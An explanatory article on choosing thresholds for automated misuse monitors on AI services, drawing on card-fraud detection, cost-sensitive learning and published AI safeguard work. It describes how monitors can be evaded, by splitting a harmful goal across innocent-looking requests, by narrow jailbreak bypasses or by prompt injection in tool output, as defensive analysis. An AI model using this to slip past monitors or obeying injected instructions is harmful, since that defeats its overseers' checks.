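# Setting thresholds for AI misuse monitors when false positives burden legitimate users

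## What a misuse monitor does and what its threshold decides

A misuse monitor is an automated system that scores requests, conversations or accounts on an AI service for signs of prohibited use. AI companies run these monitors because the models they offer to everyone can also help with forbidden work, such as writing malware or growing a dangerous pathogen. The company sets a threshold in advance, and when a score is at or above it, the software may block the answer, pass the request to a less capable model, or refer the account to a reviewer. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also stops more people who did nothing wrong. Banks have faced this trade-off for decades in detecting card fraud and money laundering, as have engineers who build alarms for computer networks.

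### What gets a score, and what follows

The smallest unit a misuse monitor checks is a single request. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs automated checks on every request to Fable, its line of highly capable public models. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

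A monitor can miss misuse if it sees only the request or only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built at Anthropic that scores the two together. It reads the request first, then keeps scoring the answer in small batches as the model writes it, and it can cut the answer off partway.

Accounts are the largest unit a monitor assesses. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra (the safety report released with the model), OpenAI says that accounts reaching set risk thresholds may get deeper automated review and, in some cases, human review. Its cybersecurity example is a user who repeatedly tries to chain software exploits together. The individual requests in such a series may not look alarming.

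The action taken above the threshold differs by category, even within one product. Most biology requests that Fable's monitor flags go to a fallback, a weaker model called Opus 5 that answers in Fable's place. No model answers attempts to extract Fable's hidden reasoning. Elsewhere, the action may be an account ban or an alert, which sends the flagged case to a person or a second system for review.

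Most large deployments also chain several monitors, each with its own threshold. OpenAI's first tier is a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. It sends flagged conversations to a slower model, trained to reason about safety policy, which places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks the high-risk classes. The first threshold can be very low here because crossing it barely affects the user. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their system silently on a month of real traffic, the first stage passed about 5.5% of it to the second, and the two together marked 0.05% of traffic for refusal. The slowest checks run after the fact. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that periodically search pooled logs for failures that real-time classifiers miss.

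### Harmful and unusual are different targets

The term "monitor" covers two quite different kinds of system. One is the misuse classifier, which learns from examples of prohibited use. The version in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) started with a written list of allowed and disallowed content, which permits a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas. Claude used the list to generate many artificial requests and answers of both kinds, and the researchers translated some of them and rewrote others in the style of known attacks. They trained the classifier on these examples and on harmless queries from a contractor, to keep it from flagging too many legitimate requests.

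An anomaly monitor learns what is normal for a user or a system and flags departures from that, rather than checking activity against a list of forbidden things. Suppose someone has used an account to write marketing copy for a year, and one night the account is used from another country to ask about protein folding. The monitor would flag the change, which could be due to a stolen password or a new job.

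Network security faced this choice early. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared anomaly detection with signature detection, which looks for patterns of known attacks. Signature detection is fast and works well on known attacks, but it misses new ones and needs constant updating. Anomaly detection could catch attacks that nobody has seen before, but a patient attacker can gradually train it to treat illicit activity as normal. In the tests Axelsson compared, the anomaly detectors' false alarm rates were several orders of magnitude too high for a human operator. Those systems are 25 years old, but part of the problem is permanent because most unusual behaviour is innocent.

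A trained classifier falls between the two because it can generalise to requests that resemble its training examples without matching any of them. Most of the real-time monitors that Anthropic and OpenAI have described are trained classifiers.

### Four outcomes, three rates

Any threshold sorts cases into four groups. Abuse that scores above the threshold is correctly flagged, and abuse that scores below it is missed, which is a false negative. Legitimate requests that score above it are false positives. Legitimate requests that score below it pass unnoticed, and they are by far the largest group.

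Three rates summarise the groups, and each has a different denominator, which is where most confusion starts.

- Recall is the share of abusive cases that the monitor flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are abuse.

A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall, so recall means little without a false-positive rate. For example, the monitor performance table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity on a deliberately hard test set, but no false-positive rate.

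### A point on a curve

When a monitor's threshold is at the top of the scale, it flags nothing, so recall and the false-positive rate are both zero. At the bottom, it flags everything and both are 100%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. A monitor that flagged cases at random would trace a straight diagonal between those two points. A useful monitor's curve bows above the diagonal, and how far it bows measures how well the scores separate abuse from everything else. The curve depends only on the order of the scores, which don't need to be probabilities, so a threshold of 0.8 on one monitor isn't comparable to 0.8 on another.

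For a given monitor, changing the threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a better monitor, one with a higher curve.

Cunningham and colleagues compared two systems after setting their thresholds so that each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Almost all of those conversations are presumably harmless, so this gives both systems roughly the same false-positive rate. The researchers then paid people to try to break the systems. The older one, which scored requests and answers separately, had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts. The newer one, which scored whole exchanges, had 2 in 226,000, or about half the rate. Two failures are too few for a reliable ratio, and the systems were guarding different Claude models, though the researchers doubt that this mattered much. A later test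 in the same work used about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, with every classifier again set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. A small separate classifier combined with a probe (a detector that reads the model's internal activations and takes very little compute) missed fewer attacks than either did alone.

Changes in deployed products are usually harder to interpret, because companies tend to change several things at once. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how, in August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable's biology classifier, retrained it, and shifted its boundary to let more benign requests through. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing. Some of that drop must come from a classifier that is better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones, and some from moving a boundary that Anthropic had deliberately set very cautiously. Anthropic checked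 that the new version still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research content, but it didn't publish recall for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from each source.

Rewriting the rules is a third kind of change, after changing the curve and moving the threshold. It alters which requests count as prohibited, and therefore which flags count as mistakes.

### Why most flags fall on legitimate users

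Precision depends on something that neither recall nor the false-positive rate contains: the base rate, or the share of all cases that are abuse. Writing *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges a day, of which 1,000 (1 in 100,000) are abusive. A monitor with 90% recall flags 900 of them and misses 100. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 100,000 of the 99,999,000 legitimate exchanges. Its precision is therefore 900 out of roughly 100,900, or just under 0.9%, which is about 111 false flags for each correct one.

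Axelsson made this argument for computer networks, imagining a site with a million log records and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion touched ten records, so 1 record in 50,000 was part of an attack. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that rate, catching 70% of intrusions instead of all of them would only lower that share to 58%. But at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be real even if the detector caught every intrusion, and Axelsson expected that everyone would ignore them by then. Axelsson concluded that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance far more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

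The same is true of the AI example. Perfect recall would raise precision from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half of all flags to be correct at 90% recall, the false-positive rate would have to drop to about 1 in 111,000.

The table shows how these numbers change at three thresholds for one invented monitor. The traffic and base rate are the same as in the example, and the middle row is the case just worked through.

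| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Abuse caught per day | Legitimate exchanges flagged per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 600 | 10,000 | 5.7% |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Low | 97% | 1% | 970 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Moving from the high setting to the middle one catches 300 more abusive exchanges but adds 90,000 false flags, or 300 for each extra catch. Moving from middle to low catches another 70 and adds nearly 13,000 false flags for each. Whether the second move is worthwhile depends on how much harm one missed exchange can do, so the choice requires a formula for the expected harm from missed exchanges and false flags.

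The base rate here is an assumption, and precision depends heavily on it. If 1 exchange in 1,000 were abusive, the middle setting would have a precision of about 47%. The same monitor at the same threshold can therefore flag mostly abusive exchanges in one stream of traffic and almost entirely legitimate ones in another.

This is also why a second check helps so much. Abuse makes up nearly 1 in 100 of the flagged exchanges, compared with 1 in 100,000 of all exchanges. Suppose a second monitor, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, examines only the flagged exchanges. It would keep 810 of the 900 real cases and about 1,000 of the false positives, for a precision of 45%, but miss another 90 real cases. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, whereas both are likely to flag a virologist's legitimate question. Cunningham and colleagues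 found that their probe and a separate classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two separate classifiers did, and they credit this for the strength of the combination.

Scoring accounts makes false positives a bigger problem if the rule is careless. A legitimate user who sends 600 requests a month, each with a 0.1% chance of a false flag, has a 45% chance of getting at least one that month. Real false flags cluster on certain users and topics, so some people would get none and others a great many. A rule that suspended accounts after one flag would soon suspend a large share of a company's heaviest customers.

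### Two older versions of the problem

In card fraud detection, a bank's software gives each payment a risk score based on features such as the amount and the shop's terminal, and has to approve or decline it while the customer waits. In the set-up of *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), the system also raises a small, fixed number of alerts each day for investigators to check afterwards, so the threshold is in effect the lowest score that still gets an alert. For nearly all other payments, the bank has to wait days or weeks, until customers report charges they didn't make, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). In measurements from a working system in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), the bank had blocked 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud,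 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days.

Anti-money-laundering monitoring looks at account activity over time. The law requires banks to watch for patterns such as a run of cash deposits just under the amount that triggers a report, or money that arrives and leaves again within hours. The payment usually goes through. The software raises an alert, an analyst at the bank closes or escalates it, and if suspicion remains, the bank files a report with a government agency, which in the United States is the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. Police or prosecutors may act on the report months or years later, or never, and the bank seldom finds out which. A bank's label for an old alert is therefore usually its own analyst's opinion, whereas a card issuer would have a customer's complaint.

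AI companies, like banks screening for money laundering, mostly don't find out what their monitors miss. No one receives a record of the harmful answers a model gave to other people, and a missed request for help with a weapon may leave no evidence that the company could connect to it. False positives are easier to discover because the blocked user sees them. Anthropic asks Fable users to report requests that its checks blocked wrongly, and says it uses the reports to narrow those checks.

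## Choosing the threshold that minimises expected cost

The best threshold depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the standard rule, which is to estimate the probability that a case is abuse, assign a cost to each kind of error, and take the action with the lower expected cost.

### The rule and its derivation

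Write *p* for the probability that a case is abuse, C_FP for the cost of a false positive and C_FN for the cost of missed abuse. Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging is a mistake only if the case is legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Letting the case through is a mistake only if it is abuse, so its expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP

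and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is a 50% probability of misuse. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1%. Only the ratio matters, so a company doesn't need to price either error in euros, but it does need to know how many false flags it would accept to prevent one miss. Elkan notes that it can therefore be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

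Correct decisions often cost something too, such as an investigator's time on a real fraud. Writing C_TP for the cost of correctly flagging abuse and C_TN for the cost of correctly letting a legitimate case through, the same comparison gives

*p* > (C_FP − C_TN) / ((C_FP − C_TN) + (C_FN − C_TP))

The first difference is the extra cost of flagging a legitimate case, and the second is the extra cost of missing an abusive one. Both should be positive. If flagging a legitimate case cost no more than letting it through, the best policy would be to flag everything.

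The four costs are easy to fill in inconsistently. Elkan's example is a well-known German loan dataset that specifies these costs: 1 for rejecting a good customer, 5 for accepting a bad one, and 0 for either correct decision. The 1 is profit the bank failed to make. But a rejected applicant brings the bank no money either way, so both rejections should have the same cost, and the profit should be entered as a gain from accepting a good customer. This mistake changes the totals but not the threshold, which is 1/6 either way because the formula uses only differences between costs. Counting the profit both as a loss when a good customer is rejected and as a gain when one is accepted would raise the threshold to 2/7. An AI company would make that error if it counted the lost value of every wrongly blocked answer and also credited itself with the value of every answer delivered.

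*Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a user guide for the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, still uses the same loan data as its example. It warns that the library's default threshold of 50% is most likely not the best one for the task.

### The matching point on the ROC curve

A company can also apply the rule to a monitor's ROC curve, without treating individual scores as probabilities. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the expected cost per case is

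*b*(1 − *r*) × C_FN + (1 − *b*)*f* × C_FP

Lowering the threshold a little raises both *r* and *f*. It pays as long as the savings from the extra catches exceed the cost of the extra false flags, so the best threshold is where the slope of the curve equals

((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (C_FP / C_FN)

When correct decisions also have costs, the two cost differences in the general formula replace C_FP and C_FN. The curve is steepest at the strict end, where the monitor flags only its highest scores. The best point moves towards that end when abuse is rarer and away from it when misses have a higher cost.

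For the invented monitor with three settings, the middle setting is best if a miss is between 300 and about 12,900 times as bad as a false flag. Moving from the high setting to the middle one adds 300 false flags per extra catch, and moving from the middle to the low one adds about 12,900. If a miss is less than 300 times as bad, the high setting is better, and if it is less than about 17 times as bad, the company should switch the monitor off. Low precision alone doesn't show that a threshold is bad. If one miss is as bad as 5,000 false flags, the company should flag anything with more than a 1 in 5,001 chance of being abuse, even though nearly all of its flags will be wrong.

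### Costs that differ from case to case

With card payments, the cost of a miss is roughly the amount of the payment. Suppose a wrong decline costs the bank €10. The bank should then decline a €200 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 10/210, or 4.8%, but a €20 payment only when it exceeds 10/30, or 33%.

Elkan gives a fuller version in dollars. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns the bank a 2% fee. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Under the general formula, the threshold for refusing a $200 payment is a 9.8% probability of fraud. The threshold never drops below about 2%, however large the payment, because the fee the bank gives up grows with the amount.

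Correa Bahnsen, Stojanovic and colleagues (2013), in *Cost Sensitive Credit Card Fraud Detection using Bayes Minimum Risk*, tested amount-based thresholds on data from a large European card processor. They counted a cost of €2.50 for contacting the cardholder after any flag, right or wrong, and the full payment amount for a missed fraud. The general formula then gives a threshold of €2.50 divided by the payment amount, or 1.25% for a €200 payment.

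They took a group of 750,000 payments with an unusually high fraud rate of 0.467% from 80 million made in 2012. They trained on the first ten months and tested on the last two, which contained 125,000 payments and about 600 frauds. The table shows the cost of several decision rules applied to a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees.

| Decision rule | Cost over the two test months |
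|---|---|
| No fraud detection | €148,562 |
| Flag above 50% | €47,669 |
| Threshold tuned on past data | €45,504 |
| Every miss assumed to cost 100 times a flag | €67,977 |
| Miss costs the payment amount | €58,165 |
| Miss costs the payment amount, probabilities corrected | €36,634 |

The last rule cost 23% less than the 50% threshold. Its recall was almost 25% lower than the tuned threshold's, but it caught the expensive frauds. Using the amounts without correcting the probabilities was worse than ignoring the amounts.

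*Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and Ottersten, 2014) later measured savings on 236,735 payments, relative to the cheaper of flagging all of them and flagging none. A random forest saved 33% on its own and 64% with the amount-based rule. A decision tree that took costs into account during training saved 71%, compared with 32% for an ordinary tree. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2020) added two more methods that use each payment's costs in training.

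These savings came with many more false positives. The accuracy figures that Correa Bahnsen and colleagues report imply that the ordinary tree flagged about 200 legitimate payments in the test data, and the cost-based tree about 3,100. The extra flags look cheap because the calculation includes only the administrative cost of an alert, and not the cost to a customer whose payment fails. Adding a realistic figure for that would raise the threshold.

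A company could estimate the cost of missed misuse by type of harm, since requests to an AI model have no monetary amount attached, and set a separate threshold for each type. The estimate would be far higher for a missed weapons request than for a missed spam campaign.

### Why the scores must be calibrated

The rule compares a probability with a threshold, so it fails if a score of 5% doesn't mean a 5% chance of abuse. A classifier can rank cases well and still get the probabilities wrong. Elkan's example is naive Bayes, which treats each feature as independent evidence. Its estimates tend to be too close to 0 or 1, although their order is usually right.

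In fraud detection, developers often cause the distortion themselves. Fraud is so rare that many of them undersample, discarding most legitimate payments before training to make the data more balanced. Fraud is then more common in the training data than in real payments, so the classifier's estimated probabilities of fraud come out much too high.

The correction is simple if the developer discards payments at random. Keeping a share β of the legitimate payments multiplies the odds of fraud in the training data by 1/β, so multiplying the classifier's odds by β undoes the change. For a score *s*, the corrected probability is

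*p* = β*s* / (β*s* + 1 − *s*)

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues published this form of the correction in 2015. It is a special case of Elkan's theorem for adjusting a probability for any change in the base rate.

The effect can be large. In the 2013 study, the balanced training set contained all 2,900 frauds but only 2,900 of roughly 622,000 legitimate payments, so β was about 1/215. A score of 50% then corresponds to a true fraud probability of 0.46%, a score of 90% to 4%, and a score of 99% to 32%. If a wrong decline costs €10, as before, the bank should decline a €200 payment only when the true probability is above 4.8%, so it should approve one that scores 90%. Without the correction, it would decline any €200 payment that scores above 4.8%, including some with a 1 in 4,300 chance of being fraud. This is probably why the uncorrected amount-based rule did so badly in the table.

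Undersampling is also a way to move the threshold. Elkan proved that if a developer keeps only a share C_FP/C_FN of the legitimate examples, a 50% threshold gives, in principle, the same decisions as the cost rule. Applying the cost rule to that classifier's raw scores would count the costs twice. Elkan recommended training on the data as they are and using the costs only to set the threshold. The card data later supported this advice. In *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with Calibrated Probabilities* (2014), Correa Bahnsen, Stojanovic and colleagues found that the full dataset gave significantly better results than an undersampled one when decisions depended on probabilities. The card processor was incorporating their method into its own system.

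A popular alternative is Platt's scaling, which fits a logistic regression from the classifier's predictions to the real outcomes. *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* examines its limitations. One is that undersampling shifts the logarithm of the odds by a constant, and a logistic curve fitted to the raw probabilities can't reproduce that shift exactly.

All these corrections depend on assumptions about what changed between the training data and live traffic. Elkan assumes that abusive and legitimate cases each look the same in both, and that only their proportions differ. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers*, analyses methods for adapting a classifier to a new base rate according to the kind of shift each one assumes. Elkan's assumption is doubtful for a misuse monitor trained largely on artificial requests, because real users ask harmless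 questions that nobody thought to generate.

The safest check is to label a sample of real traffic, but this takes a lot of labelling when abuse is rare. If a miss is 300 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is about a 0.33% probability of abuse. Reviewers would have to label around 3,000 exchanges scored near that level to find ten abusive ones, and ten are only enough to estimate the true rate to within about a third either way.

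A company could choose the threshold that would have been cheapest on past labelled cases, without relying on probabilities. When Correa Bahnsen and colleagues tried this, the cost of using a random forest fell slightly, but the cost of using logistic regression rose from €59,157 to €87,127. They attributed the increase to overfitting, meaning that the chosen threshold fit chance patterns in the old data.

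### Fixing a false-positive budget instead

Many teams never estimate the cost of a miss. They decide what share of legitimate cases they are willing to flag, then choose the threshold that catches the most abuse within that limit. This is the Neyman-Pearson approach. Cunningham and colleagues did something similar when they compared two monitors at a refusal rate of 0.1%.

A big practical advantage of this approach is that the company can set the threshold from ordinary traffic alone, because almost all of it is legitimate. The company needs examples of abuse only to measure recall, and it doesn't need to know the base rate.

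But a budget implies a ratio of costs even if nobody states one. For the invented monitor, a budget of 0.1% selects the middle setting, which is right only if one miss is as bad as 300 to 12,900 false flags. Suppose the company would accept 5,000 false flags to prevent one miss, and abuse then becomes ten times as common. The range for the middle setting falls to between 30 and about 1,290, so the cost rule now selects the low setting, while the budget still selects the middle one. If abuse stopped entirely, the budget would still allow 100,000 false flags a day.

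Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (October 2026) used a budget of 10% in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. Their benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks with tools. In one kind of attack, the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In the other, prompt injection, the agent obeys a malicious instruction in an email or other tool output. Most of the monitors were language models that read the transcript as it grew, rated suspicion from 1 to 10, and flagged the transcript if the highest rating reached the threshold.

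The results varied widely with what the monitor was given and what it judged. Within the 10% budget, a version that was given the conversation so far and judged the agent's current action caught 94% of the split-up attacks and 99.7% of the injections. A version that was given only the agent's current message caught 78% and 82%. A third was given the whole conversation but judged the intent of the tasks rather than the agent's action. It caught 96% of the split-up attacks, but on injections it couldn't meet the budget at any threshold, because it flagged at least 63% of the harmless transcripts even at the strictest one. When scores take only a few values and many harmless cases get the top score, there is no stricter threshold to move to.

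The threshold also affects when a flag arrives. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed only if it was the first and fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack. On split-up attacks, the best monitor met this standard in only half of the transcripts, mostly because monitors flagged too early. They also chose the thresholds for this measure on the same transcripts they used for scoring, which inflates the monitors' scores. With thresholds set on separate data, the share of well-timed flags fell by about 12 percentage points on average for one of the models tested.

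Whether some flags count as errors depends on what the monitor is for. In one experiment, the agent refused just before it would have taken its first harmful step. On most models, the action-based monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts, and the researchers counted those flags as false positives. That makes sense if the monitor is meant to stop harmful actions, but if it is meant to find abusive accounts, the flags are correct because the user had just asked for something harmful.

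No mass service could block 10% of its legitimate traffic, which at 100 million exchanges a day would be 10 million exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues' system marked 0.05% of real traffic for refusal, 200 times less. Flagging 10% makes more sense in a first stage like theirs, where a flag only triggers another automatic check. Earlier research on AI control, which treats the agent itself as a possible adversary, allowed expensive human review of 2% of cases.

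The benchmark can't show how its monitors would perform at a 0.1% false-positive rate, because its evaluation set for split-up attacks has only about 525 harmless transcripts and a single false flag produces a rate of 0.19%. One language model also wrote all the agent's messages and simulated the tool outputs. Pramod and colleagues caution that the results don't show the monitors are ready to block real traffic.

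### Better features instead of a lower recall

A bank can cut false positives without losing recall by giving its classifier better information. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, using about 900 million card transactions that the Spanish bank BBVA supplied from a period of roughly three years.

The researchers trained a random forest on 236 features. Some were details of the payment itself, and software generated the others automatically from the card's history, such as the average amount spent, the usual time between payments and the number of different merchants. The training, tuning and test data all came from 34,378 cards with at least one fraud. On the tuning data, the researchers picked the threshold with the highest precision among those that caught at least 89% of frauds. This reverses the false-positive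 budget by setting a minimum recall and then minimising false flags.

| System, on 1.852 million test payments | False positives | Missed frauds | Cost of false positives | Cost of missed frauds | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | 4,741 | €319,422 | €125,138 | €444,560 |
| New classifier, payment details only | 162,302 | 5,061 | €96,139 | €818,990 | €915,129 |
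| New classifier with card history | 53,592 | 5,247 | €39,342 | €638,941 | €678,283 |
| Card history, score multiplied by amount | 133,254 | 4,729 | €183,503 | €71,564 | €255,066 |

The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same method and differ only in their features. Adding card history removed two-thirds of the false positives at nearly the same recall. The third system still cost more overall than BBVA's because the frauds it missed were much larger.

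Wedge and colleagues fixed this by multiplying each score by the payment amount before applying a threshold. This ranks payments in the same order as the amount-based rule, but they tuned the cut-off to a target recall instead of deriving it from costs. From the third row to the fourth, false positives more than doubled but stayed 54% below BBVA's, and the total cost fell by about €190,000.

Whether the last change was an improvement depends on the cost of a wrong decline. The researchers put it at about €1, counting only the card fee that the bank loses and assuming that half of the declined purchases never go through on the same card. If a wrong decline cost more than about €7, the version without the amounts would be cheaper, but both versions would still beat BBVA's system by a wide margin.

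Wedge and colleagues report that precision rose from 12% to 41% before they factored in payment amounts, but those figures come from selected cards on which about 2.3% of payments were fraudulent. Across the whole dataset, the matched frauds make up about 1 payment in 8,000. At that fraud rate, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 0.4%. The false-positive rate could well be lower on cards with no fraud, but the test didn't measure it.

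An AI company could look for similar gains by giving the monitor more context, such as what the user asked earlier in the conversation or how the account normally behaves. Pramod and colleagues' results support this for attacks split across several messages, where monitors that saw the conversation so far did better than those that saw only the current message.

### When the premises fail

Card issuers know the amount of every payment, and Correa Bahnsen and colleagues found that their best method stayed the cheapest when they varied the cost of an alert from €1 to €5. AI companies have no such records. They can only estimate what a wrongly blocked user is worth to them, and a catastrophic miss could cost more than any loss in past data. A rough ratio can still be enough to choose between a few settings. The middle setting of the invented monitor is the best of the three over a 43-fold range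 of cost ratios, so a company wouldn't need to know whether a miss was as costly as 1,000 false flags or 10,000.

The rule treats the cost of each decision as independent of the others. Attackers can break that assumption by splitting an attack across several requests, so the company has to estimate the probability of misuse for the whole conversation or account. A legitimate customer's fifth wrongly declined request is also likely to do more damage than the first. And if reviewers can handle only a fixed number of alerts a day, each new alert displaces another, so the right threshold depends on what else arrived that day.

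This method assumes that thieves don't adapt, but amount-based thresholds give them a reason to make smaller payments. In the €10 example, the threshold is 4.8% for one fraudulent payment of €200 and 33% for each of ten €20 payments. The bank loses €200 in either case if all the payments go through. To account for this, it could include the likely future losses on a stolen card in the cost of missing the first payment.

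The probabilities also go out of date. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, argue that most fraud-detection algorithms rely on assumptions that rarely hold in practice, because customers change their habits, fraudsters change their methods, and most labels arrive late. A score that meant a 5% chance of fraud last spring may mean 1% or 20% now, and the bank may not have the labels to tell which.

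## Blocking harmless requests on purpose when a miss could be catastrophic

A bank that misses a fraudulent €200 payment loses about €200, but an AI company can't reliably estimate the harm from missing a request for help with a biological weapon. The result could range from nothing to a pandemic, and there are no past losses to average. The cost rule still works in principle, but it can lead to a threshold that nobody can check.

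### A threshold of one in a million

If a miss is a million times as bad as a wrong block, the company should block any request with more than about a one in a million chance of being abuse.

Nobody can show that a monitor is calibrated when it scores the chance of abuse at one in a million. To check those scores, reviewers would have to label around ten million exchanges scored near that level to find ten abusive ones. Showing only that some group of requests falls below the threshold takes less work, but they would still need about three million exchanges without a single abusive one to be 95% confident. They would also have to misjudge intent less than once in a million exchanges, even though a vaccine researcher and an attacker can ask the same question in the same words.

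The cost ratio is no easier to establish. Suppose a wrong block costs $1 and a biological attack would cost $1 trillion. If answering one abusive request raises the chance of an attack by 1 in 100 million, a miss costs $10,000 on average. If it raises the chance by 1 in a million, a miss costs $1 million, and at 1 in 100,000 it costs $10 million. No experiment could measure such small increases well enough to show which of these figures is right.

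For the invented monitor with three settings, the lowest estimate favours the middle setting and the next one favours the low setting. The highest favours blocking every request on the service, because it justifies the roughly 3.3 million false flags that a complete block adds for each extra catch compared with the low setting. The example also assumes that 1 exchange in 100,000 is abusive. Serious requests for help with weapons are probably much rarer, which would favour flagging less, though how much less is also unknown.

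### Counting only the harm that a model adds

Expected harm is the chance of each outcome multiplied by how bad it would be, added up over all the outcomes. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use it to compare the points at which AI companies consider a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. For each kind of attack, they write the expected harm in a year as

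E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The harm that AI adds is this figure with AI minus the same figure without it, summed over all kinds of attack.

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 break-ins a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $50 million. If a model's help raises the number of attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 1.5%, the expected harm rises to $90 million, so the model adds $40 million. If the criminals needed 10,000 answers from the model, each answer added $4,000 of expected harm on average, which is the cost of a miss. If a wrong block costs $1, the threshold would be 1 in 4,001, or about 0.025%.

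Real figures of this kind are mostly guesses. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their attack volumes and success rates are their own illustrative assumptions. For biology, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support a number. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. That helps with h, but there is still no figure for how much one answer changes P.

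Anterola and colleagues compare a world with AI to a world without it. For setting a monitor's threshold, it is more useful to compare the model's help with what a blocked user could still get from a search engine, another company's free model, or a weaker model from the same company. If any of these would have given the same help, allowing the request adds no harm, however dangerous the topic sounds.

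Anthropic uses this comparison in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have been rated severe if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would get the lowest rating today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

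The comparison also explains why two models from one company can have different safeguards. Opus 5 answers biology questions without a fallback because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that area than Fable, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. When Fable's monitor sends a biology request to Opus 5, the block withholds only what Fable could contribute beyond Opus 5.

### The safety margin

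A safety margin is a band of probably harmless requests that a company blocks on purpose to miss less abuse. The company decides roughly where harm begins, then sets its monitor to trigger well before that point. It only needs to know that requests get safer the further they are from harmful ones, not the exact probability of abuse at the boundary. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and that Fable 5's margin was much larger than in any earlier launch.

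Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. "Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders have a use for the work.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better ways to verify users |
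| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs | Allow, though the margin catches some |

These categories affect what a company counts as a false positive. A penetration tester breaks into a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. Fable 5's monitor is designed to block this work because it can't verify who has permission. The tester would call the block a mistake, since the request is legitimate. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 counts a blocked request as a false positive only if the classifier isn't meant to block that use, so the tester's request doesn't count.

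The margin also gives some protection against bypasses. Anthropic argues that many bypasses are narrow and get only slightly past the boundary, so they usually unlock only harmless requests in the margin. The margin would not stop a bypass that worked across a whole class of harmful requests.

### Fable 5's launch, suspension and return

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, its first model with these capabilities, only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software. On June 9 it released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of approved partners.

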